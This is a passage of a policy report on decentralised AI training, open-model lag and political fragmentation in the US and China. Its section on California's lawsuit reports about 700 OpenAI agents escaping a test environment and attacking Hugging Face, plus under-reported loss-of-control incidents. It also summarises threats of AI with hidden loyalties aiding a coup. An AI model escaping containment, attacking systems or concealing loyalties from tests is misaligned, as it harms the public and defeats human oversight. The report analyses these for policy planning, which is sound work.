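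DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, avoids most of the communication:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, using its own share of the data.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the old ones to find the total change.
4. The sites exchange their changes, average them and update the shared model. Then they start again.

DiLoCo's developers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute and that, by a simple extrapolation, training across 10,000 sites would require six times as much compute as training in one place.

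The sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of strangers trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. In each block of 4,096 changes, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It saved the rest and added them to later rounds. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

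The table shows the effect for a model of that size. Each site uploads at 110 megabits a second, the speed Lidin and colleagues assume, and each step takes about 40 seconds of computing.

| Method | Data per exchange | Upload time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 288 GB | 5.8 hours | 0.2% |
| Exchange after 30 steps | 288 GB | 5.8 hours | 5% |
| Exchange after 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes | 89% |

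Each site must also download every other site's changes. With 20 sites, that is about 37 GB per round, which takes ten minutes at the assumed download speed of 500 megabits a second. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds and that sites spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the real connections were probably much faster than assumed. At either speed, internet connections no longer prevent training a model of this size.

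Covenant's method required every site to hold the whole model, which meant having at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for these at about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join on such terms, even if the rules allow it.

The alternative is to split the model into stages, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to a machine with the next few. Avraham and colleagues compressed these results 100-fold, so that people could take part with a single consumer graphics card. Several machines hold each stage, and if one leaves, the others take over its work. Epoch AI notes that this approach suits large models because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass on but quadruples the calculations, so slow connections matter less.

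### The largest decentralised runs

Decentralised training has grown from small experiments into respectable but outdated models. In this table, the total for INTELLECT-1 is Epoch AI's estimate, and the total for Pluralis-8B is a measurement. The other two totals come from the standard approximation of six calculations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Participants |
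|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 compute providers, up to 14 sites at once |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 outside machines, about 60 at once |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented chips |

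Keiblinger, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents, but only with approved partners. Strangers could help train Covenant-72B and Avraham and colleagues' Pluralis-8B. Orion-100B has the most parameters of the four, but it was a two-day test of the technology on chips in five American data centres. Cruz's team stopped the run to save money after training it on about a thousandth of the data used for Covenant-72B.

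Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised training run by compute, at least up to mid-2026. The model scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. This was an achievement for a network of strangers, but Llama 2 came out in 2023. Clark (2026) points out in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

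Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about a thousand times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between Covenant-72B and the frontier is now closer to 10,000-fold.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that trend and the frontier's growth both continued, decentralised runs would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. More recent runs suggest slower growth. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest run grew about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but neither of the two later runs in the table came close to Covenant-72B's total.

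The gap in compute exaggerates the gap in ability. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 used about 1% as much compute as Grok 4 and only 12 times as much as Covenant-72B. It came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. A decentralised network as skilled as Moonshot, Kimi's developer, might therefore match Kimi K2.5 within a couple of years, although the frontier would have advanced by then.

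### How far open models trail

The strongest open models come from companies, and they are much closer to the frontier than anything a decentralised network has trained. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier, which is at the low end of estimates.

| What the comparison covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
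| Hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The August estimate is from the UK AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The others are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that their developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train their models to do well on the public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. An estimate of four to eight months seems reasonable for most purposes.

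Most of these models have a home state. The best open models on Epoch AI's index in May came from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all Chinese companies. A Kenyan hospital can run Moonshot's Kimi without anyone's permission, but it relies on a Chinese company for new versions. Beijing could order these companies to stop publishing models, and the hospital would then have only its existing copy, which would fall further behind every month.

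### Could the frontier itself become stateless?

Some people expect decentralised networks to do more than follow the leading AI developers. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that the usual picture of a US–China contest leaves out decentralised networks as a third competitor. For such a network to reach the frontier, training over the internet would have to be cheap, enough chips would have to be privately owned, someone would have to fund the training, and governments would have to be unable to ban it effectively.

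**Cheap training** is the most plausible of these. Pluralis-8B's chips did 63% as much training as they would have in a data centre, and Orion-100B ran at about 65% of data centre speed. Cruz argues that decentralised training can still be cheaper overall because it uses old, unwanted hardware. One copy of Orion's model ran on 16 older A100 chips for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant site.

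But by Nvidia's published speeds, the Covenant site's eight B200s do about 3.6 times as many calculations per second as the 16 A100s, so each dollar buys more computing. Orion's approach makes it cheaper to join a training run but doesn't reduce the cost of the training itself. Its organisers plan to try using spare chips that cloud companies rent out at discounts of up to 90%, which could make training cheaper too if this works.

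There are enough chips in the world for decentralised training. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. According to Epoch AI, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model like GPT-4 in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data centre big enough for a frontier model.

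The American companies that hold most of the world's AI compute have other plans for it and little reason to lend it to a competitor. Bitcoin machines can't train AI, so they are evidence only that people will buy a lot of hardware when it is profitable. The Pluralis-8B network had about as much computing power as 40 H100s, and the company that organised it supplied at least 30% of that. At the same speed per chip, repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take the equivalent of roughly 650,000 H100s.

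Of the 612 computers (counted by internet address) that applied to join the Pluralis-8B training run, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but not fast enough to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Funding is a bigger obstacle. At $50 an hour per site, Covenant's computing would have cost roughly $2 million. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a frontier training run in 2026 would cost $1.1 billion. Few donors could give that much, and a project that depended on one of them wouldn't be very independent.

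Covenant paid its contributors through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Covenant's developer then quit the network and sold its tokens, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The people who took over planned a model with a trillion parameters, but the one they have released, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion.

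Avraham and colleagues suggest a more commercial solution, in which the group could charge for access to the model and share the income. This could work because each machine holds only one stage of the model, so no contributor ever has the complete weights. The arrangement might attract investors, but the group would have to give up open weights. A model that outsiders can reach only through a paid network is also easier to shut down than one that millions of people have saved.

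A ban would be hard to enforce against a network with no main data centre and contributors in dozens of countries, but the existing networks have other weak points. A single program, the Authorizer, admits every machine to the Pluralis-8B network and can expel one by not renewing its credentials. Covenant's sites exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. The organisers could replace either, but they would probably lose time and contributors if they did so in the middle of a run.

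A hostile government could also join a network and sabotage it. Cruz's team opened an early version to the public in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately, partly because of attacks. Covenant's organisers tested whether updates improved the model and rejected bad ones. This seems to have worked against cheats who wanted money, but nobody has tried it against an intelligence agency.

A network that trains frontier models and that no government can stop is unlikely this decade. The main obstacles are money and chips, and hundreds of thousands of machines are hard to hide from a government that is looking for them.

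A mixed version, in which a network improves a model that a company has published, is much more likely. INTELLECT-2 did this in 2025, when more than 800 machines helped train QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, to reason better. This kind of training is easier to spread out because most machines only attempt problems and send back their answers. Even if Beijing stopped all new releases, networks like this could keep improving the models already published.

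### Planning value

RAND's Wild Frontier scenario, in which cheap AGI spreads to everyone, is the extreme form of open and decentralised development. A milder form already exists, because anyone can download a model a few months behind the most advanced ones. The most useful way to prepare is to find out which controls no longer work.

Chip tracking can still find the huge clusters that train frontier models, but it can't stop people from running a published model at home, and it would miss most of the machines in a network like Pluralis-8B. MIRI's draft treaty is unusually strict and would require approval for every run in the table except Orion-100B. Its limit of 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites would barely cover a Covenant site, which has about 18. A home computer with one graphics card is equivalent to a fraction of an H100, far below the limit. Better algorithms will weaken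 such limits further, just as they would help a hidden project under a US–China deal.

Licensing works only before publication, and only on companies within the regulator's reach. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would not affect the copies of Kimi already on people's computers. A treaty could do more, because the governments that signed it could stop their companies from publishing new models. But most of the best open models are Chinese, so no treaty can do much about open models unless China joins.

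The safeguards inside a model fail too. A company can train its model to refuse to help with an attack, but anyone with the weights can remove that training. The company also has no account to suspend and no record of what the user asked.

Some protections work whichever AI a criminal uses. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, and banks can delay suspicious payments. Software companies can also repair flaws faster. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would reduce this danger, including from closed models.

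The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. If testers find in January that a new closed model can break into the software that runs water plants, anyone will be able to download a model that does the same by roughly May to August. Governments should agree in advance on who receives such a warning and who pays for the repairs, because a few months is not long for utilities to replace equipment in hundreds of towns.

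The first decentralised training run above 10²⁵ calculations would be good evidence that developing frontier AI without a home state was becoming more realistic, especially if no single donor or company supplied most of the chips. An order from Beijing to stop publishing model weights would be evidence against this. Governments that rely on Chinese open models could protect themselves from such an order by saving the weights now and keeping enough hardware to run them.

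## Political fragmentation inside the United States

An export ban, a treaty with China and a promise to share American AI with allies all assume that somebody can decide for the whole United States. In this branch, nobody can. Fragmentation is the loss of a single American decision on AI, so that officials give conflicting orders and companies or foreign governments can't tell which will hold. It has four grades:

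- **Divided regulation:** Washington, the states and local governments set different rules, but they obey the courts when the rules conflict.
- **Open defiance:** one level of government ignores another's lawful order, or a court ruling.
- **Contested presidency:** two people claim the right to give orders as president, and officials disagree about whom to obey.
- **Breakdown of federal authority:** federal orders no longer work in part of the country.

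In ordinary partisanship, the two sides argue about what a decision should be, and the losing side still obeys it. On September 29, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, "What's In A Name?", November). The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to keep using "artificial intelligence" (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The two governments dislike each other, but their disagreement over a name doesn't force any AI company to choose between them.

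In late 2026, the United States has divided regulation of AI and none of the more severe grades.

### Three states with nearly the same law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

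New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The legislature had passed a much harsher version, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares the two laws. One difference is that New York's regulators can write new rules themselves.

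Illinois followed with a similar law that also requires independent audits. The law bars the state's cities and counties from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), much as the federal government would like to bar states from doing so.

State rules for frontier AI developers are fairly uniform so far, although critics complain that the states are creating a patchwork of 50 different sets. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus and mentions comparable bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The complaint is stronger for companies that use AI to hire staff or treat patients, because California's legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on one day in August (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)).

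None of this costs a frontier developer much. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company big enough to face the main duties.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

A federal statute preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. An agency's regulation can do the same if Congress gave the agency that power. An executive order only instructs the president's officials, so it can't override a state law.

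| Date | Federal move | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate considers a moratorium on state AI laws | Senators remove it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to sue states, and bars those with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband money | The Justice Department sides with xAI against two states |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a light national standard | Congress has not passed one |
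| April 2026 | The Justice Department joins xAI's suit against Colorado | Colorado replaces its law before any ruling |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission suggests that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's | The commission asks for public comments |
| August 2026 | The Justice Department backs xAI's suit against Minnesota | A judge declines to block the law, and xAI appeals |

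Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts to override state AI laws in the past year have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed statement, none of which is a statute. The state laws therefore still stand in late 2026.

Federal pressure can affect state AI laws without a court victory. After the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging the Colorado AI Act, the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had considered the company's request to block it (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. He had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the change.

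The Minnesota case concerns a ban on AI that makes fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue, and didn't discuss whether the company's constitutional argument was likely to succeed. So neither case shows whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

The Justice Department has told its task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. That argument may be hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the pigs live in other states.

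Congress could settle the matter, but its proposals conflict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But in November, Trahan called for a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. The strictest state would then set the standard in practice, which is roughly the opposite of what the White House wants.

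Senate negotiators have drafted a third option, which would override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats take control of the House in January, so an override that offers nothing in return now looks unlikely.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The suit centres on an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

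Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that the company had disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers the public. That legal category is more often applied to harms such as river pollution. OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

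Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the judge counts violations. With two defendants, counting each undisclosed incident would produce a penalty of about $265,000 for about 53 incidents, while counting each misled customer would produce $5 billion if there were a million of them.

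The court order matters more than the money because it could change how OpenAI tests its models everywhere, but it could take years to get. A nuisance case that Californian cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only after seeing strong evidence.

A federal override might not stop suits like this one. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally, and neither of Bonta's claims depends on a law specific to AI.

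State lawsuits against OpenAI have come from both parties. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). His complaint also uses the language of public nuisance. At least eight states were suing OpenAI before California did, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice.

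### Data centres on the ballot

Local governments have less legal power than states, but they control land use. On November 3, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones. Eleven of these 17 bans were in Ohio and three in Kansas, so the movement is not mainly coastal. Voters worried about electricity bills and local control, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

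These votes don't measure national opinion well, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. The country also has more than 3,000 counties, and a company that loses in one can try another. But a one-year delay would cost a 1-gigawatt site over $5 billion, at the rate the Carnegie Endowment estimates. If bans spread through the few regions that have spare power, local voters could slow the construction of US data centres without any federal decision to do so.

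### Washington's two policies

The federal government is also divided. AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29. Reuters reported in December ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor") that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

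This self-regulation exists alongside something much closer to licensing. The government asks for early access to the best models under a "voluntary framework", but in June it used export controls to show that it could force a company to withdraw one. An October article in Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. The system's details are secret, and a watchdog group is suing to see them (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

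Federal agencies also pursue conflicting AI policies. The Justice Department tries to free AI companies from state safety rules, while the Commerce Department has imposed stricter controls. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a risk, while other officials accepted the company's help testing models. These conflicts confuse companies, but they aren't fragmentation as long as the president can overrule every agency involved.

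The AI industry has funded both sides of the dispute over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, raised over $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation. Each group backs both Republicans and Democrats, so the dispute is within the parties as well as between them. There is also a split within OpenAI, which supported California's new laws on AI auditing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)) while Brockman was funding Leading the Future.

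The public seems less divided over AI than politicians are. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which most Americans want superintelligence delayed, and the data centre votes went the same way in Kansas as in California. AI might therefore set Washington against voters of both parties rather than split the country along party lines.

### Where AI is

No state has everything an AI developer needs. This table lists some of the main sites.

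| State | Companies | Data centres | Power | Chip plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia | Few of the largest new sites | Imports electricity | Mostly design |
| Texas | SpaceX, which owns xAI | OpenAI's site in Abilene | The most generation of any state, with its own grid | Samsung, Texas Instruments |
| Washington | Microsoft, Amazon | Older cloud sites | Large dams | Little |
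| Virginia | Few | The world's largest cluster | Imports electricity | Some memory |
| Tennessee | Few | xAI's site in Memphis | A federal utility | Little |
| Arizona | Few | A large cluster near Phoenix | A very large nuclear plant | TSMC, Intel |

Many of the people who direct AI development are in California, but most of the computers they use are elsewhere, which limits what any one state can do.

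### What could California stop on its own?

Suppose California decided that a San Francisco company was about to train a dangerous model in Texas, and the federal government did nothing. California couldn't seize the chips or disconnect the site, because its police have no authority in Texas. Researchers who disliked California's rules could also move to Texas.

But the executives live in California, where a judge could order the company to stop training. Managers who continued would risk being held in contempt of court, wherever the data centre was. California has additional power over OpenAI because the state's attorney general supervises the charitable assets of the nonprofit that controls the company. A temporary order might therefore stop one company from training for weeks or months.

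A California order halting one company's training run wouldn't stop xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, which could use the time to catch up. The company could also ask a federal judge to lift the order, arguing that California was regulating conduct in another state. If Washington wanted the training to continue, it could use the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from liability for obeying federal orders issued under the act. One large state can probably delay one developer, but it can't set a national limit if Washington opposes it.

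Under a 2025 Texas law, the state's grid operator can cut electricity to large new data centres when the grid is in danger of failing. The law wasn't meant for AI policy, but in a more hostile political climate a governor might be tempted to declare an emergency as a pretext for cutting their power.

### From lawsuits to defiance

US states can lawfully refuse to help carry out federal programmes, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the federal government can't force state officials to do so. Cannabis shops, for example, operate openly in many states although federal law bans the drug. Californian police could therefore lawfully decline to help federal agents remove chips from a data centre, but blocking the gate would be open defiance.

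Political fragmentation inside the United States could begin with contradictory orders to an AI company. A state judge might order the company to stop testing a model while the Pentagon orders it to continue, and a federal court would then decide which order stands. If the losing government threatened to arrest people who followed the ruling, the company could no longer avoid trouble by obeying the law.

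Relations between the federal government and some states are already bad in other areas. On October 15, the Trump administration sued California over its voter rolls, after giving it 48 hours to act on a list of alleged noncitizens, while California sued over immigration arrests in state courthouses. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases* lists many such disputes from the point of view of Democratic attorneys general. But both governments took these disputes to court, which suggests they still expected rulings to count.

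The federal government has also usually prevailed when states have defied it. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. Within three weeks, President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers.

### A disputed succession

A contested presidency would be much more dangerous, because federal power is what normally ends the less severe disputes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why AI could make it worse. A person who seizes power has always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak documents, and workers can strike. Forethought expects AI to weaken this check in three ways:

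- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests fail to find.
- A small group could have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

In January 2021, Trump considered appointing a new acting attorney general who would help challenge the election result, but he dropped the idea after senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign together. The threat worked partly because the department couldn't function without them. Such a threat would be weaker if AI could quickly take over most of their work.

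Suppose that in November 2028 two presidential candidates both claim to have won, and the sitting president supports one of them. The government already relies on an unreleased AI model far ahead of any other, and the president's staff control the accounts. They lock out officials who object. They use the model to draft emergency orders, look for legal ways to delay Congress's count of the electoral votes, and keep payments going when civil servants walk out. When the president's term ends on January 20, executives at the company that provides the model must decide which claimant's staff can log in.

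There are 74 days between election day and the inauguration. If the result were disputed in court during that time, the faction with the best AI model could make between ten months' and 50 years' worth of progress at the research speeds in *AI 2027*. The country could once survive such a dispute by waiting for it to be resolved, but progress this fast would reward a faction that pressed ahead.

This scenario requires one faction to have much better AI than everyone else. That seems unlikely in late 2026, since several companies have similarly capable models, and judges, journalists and opposition parties can buy nearly the same ones. AI could even strengthen these checks on power by helping people spot illegal orders quickly, and soldiers are still humans who can refuse to carry them out. But a gap could open if governments or companies kept their best models to themselves, and outsiders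 would find it harder to notice if federal access were secret.

If federal authority broke down completely, governors or military commanders might take over the data centres in their territory. Texas would be in the best position because it has its own grid and some chip plants, but even Texas would need memory and packaging from Asia. No state could stay at the frontier of AI alone for long. Such a breakdown is very unlikely, and the country would have such urgent problems that a separate plan for its AI would add little.

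### Why the country might hold together

A crisis does not always unite the country, though many people expect it to. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded federal surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump claimed total authority over reopening the economy, then left most of the decisions to governors, who disagreed with one another for two years. A Chinese cyberattack would probably centralise power over AI, but an accident at an American company might not, especially if half the country blamed Washington for it.

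Federal law also prevails over state law, which is the best reason to think divided regulation will stay mild. But this requires a valid federal law, and Congress has failed since 2025 to pass one overriding state rules. The federal government can make urgent national security decisions without such a law, as it showed in June.

Companies can also move to friendlier states. This option works well for new data centres and discourages states from asking too much, but it is less effective against rules that depend on a company's revenue and customers. A developer that left New York for Texas would still have to register with New York to offer its models there, and few companies would give up customers such as New York's banks to avoid registering.

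These arguments suggest that open defiance over AI alone is unlikely. They are less reassuring about a contested presidency, because the two claimants would be fighting over centralised power.

### Planning value

American officials should decide now who can give a frontier developer a binding order if the presidency is in dispute. Congress could require both parties' leaders to approve any new government use of a frontier model during such a dispute, and prevent either claimant from locking out the other's staff. Forethought also recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and require military systems to obey the law instead of particular people. These steps would cost little and would also help against a rogue official or a supplier's bankruptcy.

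A president's promise to an ally or rival may not bind the US states. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the president couldn't compel it without an act of Congress. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. A president who promised China or Britain that inspectors could visit every large data centre might likewise need Congress to make the states cooperate.

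One president's promise may not bind the next. If each new president had, hypothetically, a 30% chance of cancelling an agreement, it would have a 49% chance of surviving two changes of president. Allies should ask for a statute when a promise is important, and otherwise plan for it to last about one term.

Foreign safety institutes could also talk directly to the states. The federal testing framework is secret, but from next year the largest developers will report incidents to New York within 72 hours. The institutes could ask California and New York now what they would be allowed to share.

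The clearest sign that divided regulation was turning into defiance would be a federal or state official openly ignoring a court ruling about AI. For a contested presidency, the sign to watch for is one office gaining sole control of a model that nobody else in government can use or inspect. Congress has until November 2028 to pass rules preventing this, and the parties will find it easier to agree on them before they know who will win the election.

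## Political fragmentation inside China

Accounts of the AI race usually treat China as more united than the United States. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that Chinese institutions may act differently, but assumes that the country as a whole will either race for the frontier or not. This simplification is convenient for an American strategist, but it leaves out how much happens between Beijing issuing an order and a county 2,000 kilometres away carrying it out.

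### Bargaining under one party

The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described that gap in 1988, in a study that Brødsgaard credits with the term "fragmented authoritarianism". The party's top leaders can overrule anybody, but they have time for only a few issues. Ministries, provinces and state companies bargain over the rest. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. A policy's sponsors usually have to offer something to the people who will carry it out.

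The Three Gorges Dam is a good example. Sichuan would lose land and have to resettle residents, while provinces downstream would get the flood protection. Officials argued over the dam for decades before construction began in 1994.

Lieberthal, in *The "Fragmented Authoritarianism" Model and Its Limitations*, explains that the reforms of the late 1970s gave scholars unprecedented access to Chinese government agencies. The army and the top leadership stayed much more secretive, so the model is a better guide to decisions about projects such as power stations than to military decisions. *A Political Give and Take*, an interview published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, extends the model to foreign and security policy, where it describes bargaining, lobbying and "even defiance". Brødsgaard prefers the term "integrated fragmentation". The party still appoints the people who run the ministries,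 provinces and state companies, so a governor who bargains too hard can lose the job.

### Too many computing centres, too few good chips

Local governments have built AI computing centres much faster than companies' demand for them has grown. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that China had more than 500 operating by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. Average utilisation is only about 30%. At one site in the west, less than 20% of the racks are filled in a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

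Local officials earn credit for the money invested and the number of racks installed, while companies care about what an hour of computing costs. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 put AI in their latest five-year plans, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted province, also keeps building, according to *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties winning investments from some major cities.

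AI companies can't get enough advanced chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, according to 赛格大道, but Chinese customers want over 4.2 million. Idle computing capacity elsewhere doesn't fill the gap, because much of it is weak or runs incompatible software. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) also blames poor coordination between suppliers and users.

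The extent of the waste is uncertain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, call the belief that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. They count over 24 gigawatts of capacity and note that published estimates differ 15-fold. Their count covers all data centres, while the 30% figure is for AI centres, so both could be right. Some sites are also busy. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost none of the chips in its cloud servers were idle.

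### Companies and the party

The government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even when the companies would prefer better foreign ones. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's processors. Companies can partly avoid this pressure by computing abroad. ByteDance alone has invested over $2.1 billion in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to 赛格大道. This gives ByteDance more computing power but doesn't help fill empty data centres in western China.

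Releasing open weights causes another conflict, because it wins foreign users but puts the models beyond the government's control. In July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech later that month, but Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster argues that the leadership hasn't yet decided how to balance these aims.

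In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to transferring a model abroad but not to foreigners using it online. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had meanwhile completed a registration process for open release. The combination looks like a compromise reached through bargaining, although outsiders don't know who argued for what.

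DeepSeek has since added its own test, in a policy it published on December 3. A model that it has approved for online use needs separate approval before release as open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). So a private company is helping to decide which Chinese models the world can download, within limits that the government can tighten.

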